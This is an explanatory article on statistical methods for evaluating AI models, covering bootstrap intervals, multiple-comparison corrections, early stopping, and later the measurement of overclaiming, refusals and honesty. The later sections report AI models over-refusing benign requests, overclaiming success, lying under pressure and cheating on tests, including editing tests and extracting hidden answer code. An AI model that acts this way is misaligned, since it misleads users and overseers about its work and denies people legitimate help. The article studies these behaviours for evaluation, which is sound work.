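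Bootstrapping a noisy experiment still gives a wide interval. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), GPT-5.4's three-run average on coding tasks fell by 17.4 points when the researchers changed the users' personas. The 95% interval, from 10,000 resamples of the tasks, runs from 7.0 to 28.6 points. The drop is almost certainly real, but its size is very uncertain.

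A bootstrap over few clusters has the same problem as one over few tasks. An evaluator generalising from SWE-bench Verified to other Python projects would have to resample whole projects, of which there are only 12. Django supplies nearly half the suite, but about 35% of the resamples would contain no Django tasks at all, and others would contain Django two or three times. The spread of the results would depend mostly on how often Django was drawn.

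If all the results are the same, every bootstrap resample is the same too. A model that passed 30 of 30 tasks passes 30 of 30 in every resample, so the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%, as the usual interval does. The interval for a paired difference also has zero width when two models get the same result on every task. After 30 such tasks, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on how often the models disagree on similar tasks is still 11.6%. If they disagreed that often and one model won every disagreement, it could lead by 11.6 points.

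The bootstrap also handles rankings poorly. If two models are equally good and one is ahead by luck, the resamples center on the observed lead, so the lucky model ranks first too often. Xu and colleagues therefore draw fewer tasks in each resample than the suite contains, about 268 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. This makes scores vary more between resamples, so the observed lead has less effect on the ranking. They then rescale the errors to fit the full suite.

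### When a formula is enough

Miller calls the bootstrap "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used". For an average over tasks, the formula and the bootstrap estimate the same standard error, but the bootstrap adds simulation error. Wang adds that Efron, who introduced the bootstrap in 1979, later wrote with Tibshirani that it isn't needed for the standard error of an average.

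The 2026 post *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation*, by engineers at the job-search company Indeed, proposes the bootstrap for evaluations with several runs per input. If the bootstrap draws whole inputs, with all their runs, it still gives practically the same standard error as the formula applied to the per-input averages.

The bootstrap is more useful when the reported figure is not a simple average. The cost per solved task, for example, is total spending divided by the number of tasks solved, and both vary with the tasks drawn. The evaluator can recompute the ratio on each resample instead of deriving a formula for its error. The same applies to a mutation score that divides total mutants killed by total mutants, when the number of mutants varies by task.

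Some ratios do have a formula. The F1 score, which combines the share of real faults that a code reviewer finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). Bowyer and colleagues derive its approximate standard error:

√(F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)).

With 40 hits, 10 false alarms and 20 misses, F1 is 72.7% and its standard error is 4.8 points. In one paper's simulations, bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value too rarely, and the paper recommends a Bayesian method instead. For a ratio such as F1, there is therefore good reason to use the bootstrap on a large suite, but less reason on a small one.

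When the evaluator has at least *k* runs per task, a suite's pass@k is an average of one estimate per task, so the usual confidence interval formula works if there are enough tasks. Bowyer and colleagues, however, consider it unclear how to build such an interval for pass@k. The bootstrap also works if it resamples whole tasks and keeps each task's runs intact. Resampling runs within a task would bias the score. If one of five runs passed, pass@5 for that task is 1, but five draws with replacement would miss the successful run 33% of the time.

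When a composite score combines pass rates from several suites with ratings and costs, the evaluator can use a stratified bootstrap, resampling tasks separately within each suite and recomputing the composite each time. This keeps each suite's share of the tasks fixed. *AgentHPOBench* resamples within its research categories in the same way.

### Error bars on published coding scores

Many published error bars come from resampling runs within each task. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models from April 2025, uses this method for the 95% intervals on its capability tests. OpenAI warns that these intervals leave out variation between tasks and can be too narrow when a pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts.

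The missing variation is a problem for large datasets as well as the "very small datasets" OpenAI associates it with, because the proportions of task noise and run noise don't depend on the number of tasks. In the invented 500-task example, drawing runs within tasks gives model A's own score a standard error of 0.6 points, but the right figure for a claim about tasks of this kind is 1.8. The shortfall is greater than for A's lead over B because task noise makes up more of the error of a single score.

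In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo quotes a label Anthropic has used, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". He points out that readers can't tell from it whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what level. If "within problems" means that Anthropic resampled the runs for each problem, the bars reflect only run noise and support claims about those problems alone.

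Other publishers give even less detail. According to Arawjo, Scale AI prints a plus-or-minus figure that it labels only as a "range" on its full leaderboard, and the research group Epoch AI identifies its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. He found clearly labelled 95% intervals only in a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing how long a task models can complete.

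Some developers report several trials instead. According to a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the SWE-bench results are averages over five trials. On the multimodal version, whose problem reports include images, the average was 59.0% and single trials ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%. A range like this shows how much another trial might differ, but it also leaves out task noise.

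Readers can often work out what an unlabelled error bar means by computing √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*) from the pass rate and the number of tasks. For a pass rate of 60% on 500 tasks, this is 2.2 points. With one run per task, a bar of about 2.2 points on each side is probably a standard error, and one of about 4.3 points is probably a 95% interval. A bar of half a point almost certainly leaves out task noise, because more runs alone would not reduce the error that far on a typical coding suite.

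## More than two models, and looking at results early

Six models make 15 pairs. If all six are equally good, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a false difference in any one pair. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference among the 15 pairs would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

The pairwise tests are not independent, because a model that scores high by luck beats several rivals at once. False findings are therefore concentrated in fewer leaderboards than they would be if the tests were independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one false difference appeared in 19% of the trials, compared with the 26% expected from six independent tests. For six models, the same pattern gives about 37%, still far above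 5%.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs, so a p-value has to be below 0.0033. A's five-point lead in the invented 500-task example has a p-value of 0.031, which is significant if A and B were the only models tested, but not if they were two of six.

Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure are less strict. Suppose a company compares five new models with its current one. Both methods sort the five p-values from smallest to largest and give each its own limit:

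| Invented p-value | Uncorrected limit | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.010 | 1 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | 2 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.020 |
| 0.029 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.017 | 3 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.030 |
| 0.043 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | 4 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 1 = 0.050 | 5 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.050 |
| Significant differences | 4 | 2 | 3 |

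Holm's method works down the list from the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its limit. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the last p-value within its limit and counts it and all the smaller ones as significant. Bonferroni would count only the first on the list.

Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. To see why, suppose *m* of the comparisons are between equally good models. Just before the first false finding, all *m* are still on the list, so the limit is at most 0.05/*m*. The chance that any of their p-values falls below 0.05/*m* is at most *m* × 0.05/*m*, or 5%, however the tests are correlated.

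Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. That suits a developer screening hundreds of training checkpoints, who can tolerate a few false leads because later tests will catch them. Its usual guarantee requires independent tests or a certain kind of positive correlation, and comparisons that share a model may not meet that condition. Holm's method is safer for a public claim that one model beats another.

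Software often reports Holm's results as adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. It multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons left on the list, and if the result is lower than the previous adjusted value, it repeats that value instead. The five p-values above become 0.020, 0.044, 0.087, 0.087 and 0.300. This repetition also explains why gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points all have an adjusted p-value of 0.065 in the MMLU case study by Chandrahas.

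Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs of the nine models, although the paper discusses only the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking. Thirty-six is the right count because the scores determine which models are adjacent. A company that decides in advance to compare five candidates only with its current model needs to correct for five comparisons, rather than all 15 pairs among the six models.

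Kotawala calculates that with 40 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction multiplies the number of questions needed to detect a given gap by 2.11, and that Holm's method requires no more questions than Bonferroni. On the invented 500-task suite with one run per task, correcting for 15 pairs raises the smallest detectable difference from 6.1 to 8.3 points.

### One model for all the scores

Mandujano Reyes proposes analysing all the scores together instead of pair by pair. The statistical model treats each score as a sum:

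score = overall average + effect of the language model + effect of the question + noise.

The question effect accounts for difficulty that the language models share, as pairing does. An analysis of variance then divides the variation between the models' averages by the noise to get *F*, scaled so that it is about 1 when all the models are equally good. A large *F* means that at least one model differs from the others.

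With two models, the *F* test gives the same p-value as the paired test, because *F* is the square of the paired test's ratio of lead to standard error. In the invented 100-task example, the variation between A and B is 0.125 and the noise is also 0.125, which makes *F* 1. A's lead and its standard error are both 5.0 points, so the paired ratio is also 1.

Mandujano Reyes applied this to six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. *F* was 4.45 (p = 0.0005), compared with 2.90 (p = 0.013) when the analysis ignored which question each score came from. In paired tests, 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and 3 did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction.

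A version of the statistical model that also included an effect for each subject confirmed only two of those three differences. The third pair had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the limit of 0.0033, so that result is borderline.

Pairwise tests still need correction after a significant *F*. If one of six models is clearly worse than the rest, *F* will nearly always be significant, and the other five still make ten pairs in which false differences can appear. The basic joint model also uses one noise level for every pair, but closely related models have less noise between them, as Wang's all-pairs comparison shows. The joint model is most useful when questions come in clusters or some results are missing. For a complete table of results on unrelated tasks, paired tests with Holm's correction are simpler and give each pair its own standard error.

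### Intervals that do not overlap

Some leaderboards use a simpler rule and treat two models as different only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. Scale AI's *MASK*, a leaderboard for honesty, ranks each model at 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own.

When two models have equal standard errors, their 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping once the lead exceeds 2 × 1.96, or 3.92, standard errors of a single score. An unpaired test requires a lead of only 2.77 standard errors, and a paired test requires about 1.96 if the correlation between the models' scores is 0.5, which is typical.

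In the invented 500-task example, A's interval runs from 58.8% to 67.2% and B's from 53.7% to 62.3%. The intervals overlap, but A's lead is significant on the paired test. A would need a lead of 8.6 points for the intervals not to overlap, but only 4.4 points to pass the paired test. If A's true lead were 6.1 points, the paired test would detect it 80% of the time, while the intervals would fail to overlap about 13% of the time.

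With paired data, the non-overlap rule has a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. That is as strict as a Bonferroni correction for about 500 comparisons, the number of pairs among 32 models. A large leaderboard needs a correction of this kind, but the rule's strictness depends on how correlated the models are rather than how many there are.

A model can also rank higher because its score is less precise. On the MASK leaderboard as of September 2025, Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) ranks fourth with 87.87 ± 3.76, ahead of a fifth-ranked model with 89.27 ± 2.01. It ranks higher despite its lower score because its wider interval overlaps the intervals of more of the models above it.

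MASK's intervals probably leave out task noise too. Scale AI reports 61.60 ± 0.86 for o1-Pro, but one run on the 500 examples would have a margin of 4.3 points. The rule may therefore be too strict for these 500 examples and too lenient for similar ones.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build an interval for each model's rank by running a paired test on every pair of models and applying Holm's correction. Suppose model A is one of six models. If one of the others is significantly better than A and two are significantly worse, A's rank lies between 2 and 4. When they analysed 15 models on MMLU and treated every answer as independent, the ranks were clear. The intervals widened when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, and three models could then each have been fourth.

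### The best of many scores

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if every score is unbiased, because the model on top is more likely to have been lucky than unlucky. Suppose ten equally good models each attempt the 500 invented tasks once. On average, the top scorer will be about 2.4 points above its true level and about 0.8 points ahead of the runner-up.

Repeated submissions of one agent have the same effect. The score from a single run of the invented suite has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a team that reports the best of three runs gains about 1.2 points on average, and one that reports the best of ten gains about 2.2. Choosing the best of many prompts or checkpoints by their scores on the suite inflates the reported score in the same way.

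Xu and colleagues call this the winner's curse, a term from the study of auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated most. They note that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. If 100 equally good agents submitted scores one after another, luck alone would raise the record about four times after the first entry. Thirteen rises suggest real progress, but each record score is likely to be somewhat inflated.

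The direct remedy is to test the winner again and report only the new result. Rerunning the same tasks removes the effect of lucky runs, but only new tasks correct for a suite that happened to favor the winner. If neither is possible, Xu and colleagues' resampling method gives a corrected score.

### Stopping when the result looks clear

Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B on 100 tasks, checks whether the lead is significant, and adds another 100 tasks if it isn't. Each look at the results is another chance to get a significant lead by luck, and the evaluator stops at the first one. If the models are equally good, up to five looks at the 5% level give a false positive 14% of the time, up to ten looks 19%, and up to twenty looks 25%. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain eventually. Adding runs on a fixed suite until the result is significant also raises the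 false positive rate for claims about that suite.

Checking results early produces more false differences when more models are compared. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models on 2,000 tasks and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Even with Holm's correction for the 15 pairs at each check, 30% of the simulations produced a false difference with McNemar's exact test, and 51% did with the usual paired formula. With a single planned check, both rates were below 4%.

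One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach, long used in clinical trials, with thresholds from Pocock. With five equally spaced looks, the evaluator stops and declares a difference only if the lead exceeds 2.41 standard errors, rather than 1.96, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. In the invented example, that means a lead of about 12 points after 100 tasks or 5.3 after 500. To keep 80% power, the evaluator has to raise the maximum number of tasks by about 23%, but will often stop much sooner if one model is far ahead.

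The evaluator may also stop because the lead is clearly too small to matter, or because the interval is narrow enough. When Arviv and colleagues replayed results for 206 models that handle images and text, stopping at a margin of ±2.5 points made 80% of the examples unnecessary. They don't correct for the number of pairs of models compared, so a leaderboard would have to. A lead that ends a test early is likely to be exaggerated, like any significant lead on a small suite.

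The other remedy lets researchers look at the results after every task. Khosravi and Huo use imaginary gamblers who each start with one unit of money and bet a fixed fraction of what they have on A at every task. With a fraction of 0.12, a gambler's money is multiplied by 1.12 when only A solves the task and by 0.88 when only B does. Otherwise it stays the same. If the models are equally good, the bets are fair, so the average gambler's money stays at one unit. The chance of ever reaching 40 units can't exceed 1 in 40, because otherwise the average would be above one.

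The evaluator runs one set of bets on A and another on B, and declares a winner when the average money in either set reaches 40 times the starting stake. The total chance of a false positive is at most 2 in 40, or 5%, however often anyone looks at the results. Betting in the same way against other possible leads gives a confidence sequence, an interval that contains the leads not yet ruled out and is valid at every look.

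With A ahead by 75 disagreements to 50 in the invented 500-task example, Khosravi and Huo's default set of five fractions gives an average of only 4.9 units. If the disagreements continued in the same proportion, the evaluator would need just over 1,000 tasks to reach 40 units. A single planned test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.031, so being free to stop at any time requires many more tasks here. Kotawala finds a similar increase on MMLU-Pro, where continuous monitoring required about 2.15 times as many questions.

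Khosravi and Huo describe the loss from looking early as small, but every method they compare corrects for many pairs on a fixed benchmark. Halfway through, their method matched or beat the best single-look method on five of six benchmarks. In the six-model simulation, it produced a false difference only 1.6% of the time. The method requires running the tasks in random order.

### How much of a suite is enough

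Early stopping saves the most when models are far apart in performance. The 2026 survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* notes that close models may need almost the full benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, measured the saving by replaying completed results from public agent benchmarks. For each pair of agents, Huang revealed the tasks in many different orders and checked whether the first part of each order led to the same verdict as the whole suite.

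One agent is judged better, or not better, if at least 95% of resamples of the tasks seen so far agree and those tasks cover every group, such as every code project, roughly in proportion. Otherwise the comparison is unresolved. A share of the suite counts as large enough if this rule gives the wrong verdict in at most 5% of cases and leaves at most 25% unresolved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed to reproduce the full verdict |
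|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (agents that operate apps) | 585 | 15% |
| tau-bench (agents that serve customers) | 278 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | more than 95% |

The limit on unresolved comparisons matters because a rule can avoid errors by deciding only the easy cases. On SWE-bench Verified, using a quarter of the tasks kept errors within the error limit but left 93.64% of the comparisons unresolved.

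The 90% figure is partly due to Huang's rule, which requires at least one task from every project. Flask has only one task, so the rule can't settle a comparison until that task has run. Closely matched agents don't fully explain the figure, since more than two thirds of the pairs on Verified differed by over 10 points, a gap that 125 tasks would often reveal. The required share also stayed at 90% when Huang asked only whether one agent led by more than 5 or 10 points. An evaluator who runs the rare projects first, or relaxes the coverage rule, might need far fewer tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, slightly relaxing the rule cut the required share to 75%.

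Dropping coverage altogether is risky, though. On tau-bench, starting with the cheapest quarter of the tasks used only 11.5% of the cost, but it always left the task groups inadequately covered. It also missed both leads of more than 10 points on the full suite.

Huang's percentages don't measure what would happen on new tasks, because every replay reorders the same completed results and treats the full suite's outcome as correct. If one agent solves 396 tasks and another 395, a partial run counts as correct when the first agent comes out ahead, even though another set of 500 tasks could easily reverse that one-task lead.

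## Honesty and refusal rates

A pass rate counts all failures equally, but some are worse for the user than others. If a model fails to fix a bug and says so, the user knows the bug is still there. If it reports that the bug is fixed, the user may not find out until customers run into it. A pass can also be misleading if the model got it by tampering with the tests.

### Five outcomes of an attempt

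An attempt at a coding task can end in one of these ways:

- **Solved:** the patch does what the task asked.
- **Failed and admitted:** the patch does not work, and the model's final message makes that clear.
- **Overclaimed:** the patch does not work, but the final message reports success.
- **Cheated:** the patch passes the tests by a route that the task forbids, such as editing the tests.
- **Refused:** the model declines to try.

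Automatic tests only separate passes from failures, so they count cheating as success and group the other three outcomes together. To tell the outcomes apart, the grader has to read the final message and the log of what the agent did.

Some attempts don't fit neatly into one category. A model can fix the bug and still falsely claim to have run tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, describes a test that counts any misleading statement in the final message, including false claims to have checked the work. Omissions are harder to classify. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Evaluators need to decide how to classify such reports before they see which model wrote them.

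### Which cases to divide by

Suppose that two models attempt the same 100 tasks, and neither cheats or refuses:

| Invented example, 100 tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 90 | 60 |
| Failed and admitted | 7 | 32 |
| Overclaimed | 3 | 8 |
| Overclaims per failure | 30% | 20% |
| Overclaims per task | 3% | 8% |
| Overclaims per report of success | 3.2% | 11.8% |

Model A looks worse per failure and better per task, and both comparisons are correct. The rate per failure measures how often a model makes a false report after it has failed. The rate per task measures how often users will receive a false report. For someone who has just read "the bug is fixed", the last row gives the chance that the message is false. A statement that a model "overclaims 20% of the time" is hard to interpret without the denominator.

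The rates per failure are also imprecise because A failed only ten times. The 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small counts, run from 11% to 60% for A and from 10% to 35% for B.

Dividing by failures also loses the pairing, because the two rates cover different tasks. A failed 10 tasks and B failed 40, so at most 10 tasks count toward both rates. A's failures are probably among the hardest tasks, and a model may report differently on hard tasks than on easy ones, so a difference between the rates may reflect task difficulty as well as honesty. Keeping only the tasks that both models failed would restore the pairing but leave at most 10 pairs, whereas the rate per task uses all 100.

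An evaluator who wants to know how models behave after failing can instead use tasks that no honest attempt can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes such tasks by altering the tests of existing ones. The "one-off" version changes one expected result so that it contradicts the written request, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts another. The instructions tell the model to follow the request and to stop and explain if the tests are wrong, so any pass counts as cheating. Cheating rates have the same denominators for every model, 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench in each version.

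GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks (95% interval 71% to 80%) but on 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (3 of 103, 95% interval 1.0% to 8.2%). On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, it cheated 54% of the time. The intervals assume that the tasks are independent and that each was run once.

Cheating rates depend on the instructions as much as on the model. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a looser prompt to 1% under the strictest one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting models end the attempt and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Any report of a cheating rate or comparison of two models therefore needs to include the prompt.

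The measure counts only cheating that works. A model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that stops and explains. This may partly explain why Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic uses impossible coding problems too. According to *Section 4a*, part of a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. All four figures are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per condition. With only 40, the interval around 20.0% would run from about 10% to 35%, and an unpaired test would not find a significant difference between the two models even with the discouraging prompt.

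### Rare events

Honest models seldom overclaim, so evaluators often find only a few cases or none. A model that overclaims on 3% of tasks still has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 tasks with no overclaims. In general, finding no overclaims in *n* tasks rules out only rates above about 3/*n*, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks with no overclaims.

Three overclaims in 300 tasks is an observed rate of 1%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single rate, runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, so the true rate could be nearly three times the observed one.

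Comparing two rare rates takes far more cases. To tell a rate of 1% from one of 2%, with the usual 80% power, the evaluator needs

*n* = 7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

independent cases per model. Pairing saves less here than it does for pass rates unless both models tend to overclaim on the same tasks. If half of the first model's overclaims fell on tasks where the second also overclaimed, a paired comparison would still need about 1,560 tasks.

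When events are this rare, a single case can change whether a difference is significant. Suppose that B alone overclaims on 8 tasks and A alone on 1. McNemar's exact test, which uses only the tasks where the models differ, gives p = 0.04. If a reviewer finds one more overclaim by A alone, the split becomes 8 to 2 and p rises to 0.11. In the earlier example, with 8 overclaims by B and 3 by A, the difference could not be significant however the overclaims overlapped. Even if B also overclaimed on all three of A's tasks, the split would be 5 to 0, with p = 0.06.

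Evaluators often run each prompt many times to catch rare behaviour. Thirty runs of 10 prompts give 300 responses but test only 10 situations, and if three responses contain overclaims, all three might come from the same prompt. As with repeated runs of a coding task, the evaluator should average the runs within each prompt before calculating a standard error for prompts of this kind. Reporting how many prompts produced at least one overclaim also helps, because overclaims on three of the 10 prompts suggest a wider problem than overclaims on one.

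Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*, a Bulgarian news report, describes a test by the AI-security company Gray Swan, which measured how often models gamed their score instead of doing the task in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One scenario in 25 is 4%, so the 0.8% rate presumably averages several runs per scenario.

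If the scenarios have equal weight, the 3.3-point gap between Astra and the Claude models could come from a single scenario in which the Claude models cheat on about 80% of runs and Astra never does. The gap between the Claude models and Grok would have to come from at least 12 scenarios.

### Requests to refuse and requests to accept

Refusing a benign request is a mistake, so a model's refusal rate on benign requests should be reported separately from its rate on requests it should refuse.

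*RefusalBench* measures refusal rates on both dangerous and benign prompts in biological research, where the two are easier to tell apart than in most coding work. Nine of the models it tests refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on benign prompts range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. A researcher could hardly use Kimi K2.6 for benign work in this field, yet a table that reported only dangerous prompts would show the two models as nearly equal.

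The benchmark also combines the two rates into one score, Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dangerous prompts minus the rate on benign ones. This score can again hide how models differ. GLM-5 scores 0.73 because it refuses about 73% of the dangerous prompts and none of the benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.68 because it refuses practically all of the dangerous prompts but also 32% of the benign ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, but J weights them equally.

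Each refusal rate on benign prompts comes from 235 responses, five to each of 47 prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77%. Treating the 235 responses as separate cases gives an interval of 71% to 82%. If all five responses to a prompt always agreed, there would be only 47 independent cases, and the interval would be 63% to 87%. The right interval for prompts of this kind lies between these two, probably nearer the wider one, because a prompt's wording strongly affects whether a model refuses it.

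Claude Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the benign prompts, 20 percentage points less than Opus 4.7. Part of that drop may come from a change in judges, because two of the three models that judged the responses became unavailable and *RefusalBench* replaced them before testing Opus 4.8. Having the new panel grade Opus 4.7's old responses would show how much of the drop is due to the new judges.

Developers' reports also separate the two rates. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. A single refusal rate would have shown only that Sonnet 5 refuses more.

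Reports on requests that a model should refuse should state the number of attempts, because an attacker can try again. If a model refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 14% chance of complying at least once in 15 attempts. One OpenAI test accounts for this with the same idea as pass^k, counting a success only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in every attack that the attacker's budget allows.

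### Refusals on a coding suite

When a model refuses a task in an ordinary coding suite, the evaluator must either score the refusal as a failure or drop the task. As with timeouts, the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A refuses 20 of 100 tasks, perhaps because they involve security flaws, and solves 56 of the other 80. Model B attempts all 100 and solves 60, including 8 of the 20 that A refused. B leads 60% to 56% if refusals count as failures, but A leads 70% to 65% if those 20 tasks are dropped for both models.

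| Invented example, 100 tasks | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score refusals as failures | 56% | 60% | −4 points |
| Drop the 20 tasks for A only | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Drop the 20 tasks for both models | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| If A had attempted every task | 62% | 60% | 2 points |

The last row assumes that A would have solved 6 of the 20 refused tasks, a number an evaluator cannot observe. Dropping the refused tasks overstates A's ability because they are harder than the rest. B solved 40% of them and 65% of the others. Dropping them for both models keeps the comparison paired but still leaves out tasks on which A would have done badly.

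Scoring refusals as failures is right for a buyer, because a refused job doesn't get done. To describe what A can do, the evaluator can report both extremes. If A had failed all 20 tasks it refused, it would have solved 56% overall, and if it had solved them all, 76%. Its lead over B is therefore between −4 and 16 points, before allowing for sampling error. A standard error computed on the other 80 tasks would not include this uncertainty.

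Refusing can also improve an honesty score. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They use neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then pressure it to say something else. A false statement counts as a mistake rather than a lie if the model believes it. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest.

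On its MASK leaderboard, Scale AI classifies each response as a lie, as honest or as evasive, and defines the honesty score as the share of responses that are not lies. Responses where the model evades the question or has no stable belief make up about 25% to 35% of the total, and all count toward the score. The 61.6% score for OpenAI's o1-Pro therefore includes evasive responses as well as honest ones, and the model lied in the other 38.4%. If its share of evasive responses was in the usual range, between 51% and 59% of the statements it did commit to were lies.

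Later models score much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, from the same third-party summary of Anthropic's card, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. With 500 unrelated cases and one run each, Mythos Preview would lead Opus 4.6 by about three standard errors even without pairing, while Opus 4.6 would lead Sonnet 4.6 by only 0.6 standard errors.

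### Three ways to count cheating

When a model cheats on a task, as when it refuses one, the result doesn't show whether it could have solved the task legitimately. METR (2026) had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

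| How METR counted Sol's cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, while the interval for the standard method spans a factor of 8. Each interval includes only the sampling error under one counting rule, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of rule.

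Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which provide most of the information about a horizon this long. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Scoring cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and scoring it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

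Publishing all three estimates shows readers how much the estimate depends on the rule. An evaluator who publishes only one should choose the rule before seeing the results, as with timeouts.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

METR's figures also depend on how well it detected the cheating. Language models now do much of this classification, and they miss some real cases and flag some false ones. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real overclaims it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest reports it doesn't flag.

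Suppose that a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 50 of 1,000 reports. The observed rate is 5%, but honest reports are so common that even a small share of them produces many false flags. The expected rate of flags is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87 ≈ 2.3%.

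With 23 real overclaims among 1,000 reports, the grader would catch about 21 and wrongly flag about 29 honest reports. More than half of its flags would therefore be false.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, which dates from 1978, to language-model graders. The evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of reports that people have also labelled. Those estimates have errors of their own, which widen the interval:

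standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m*₁] / (*s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* reports and *θ* is the corrected rate. The specificity *s*₀ comes from *m*₀ honest reports in the calibration set, and the sensitivity *s*₁ from *m*₁ overclaims.

| Invented example: 50 flags in 1,000 reports | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
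|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| Corrected, sensitivity and specificity known exactly | 2.3% | 0.8 points | 0.7% to 3.9% |
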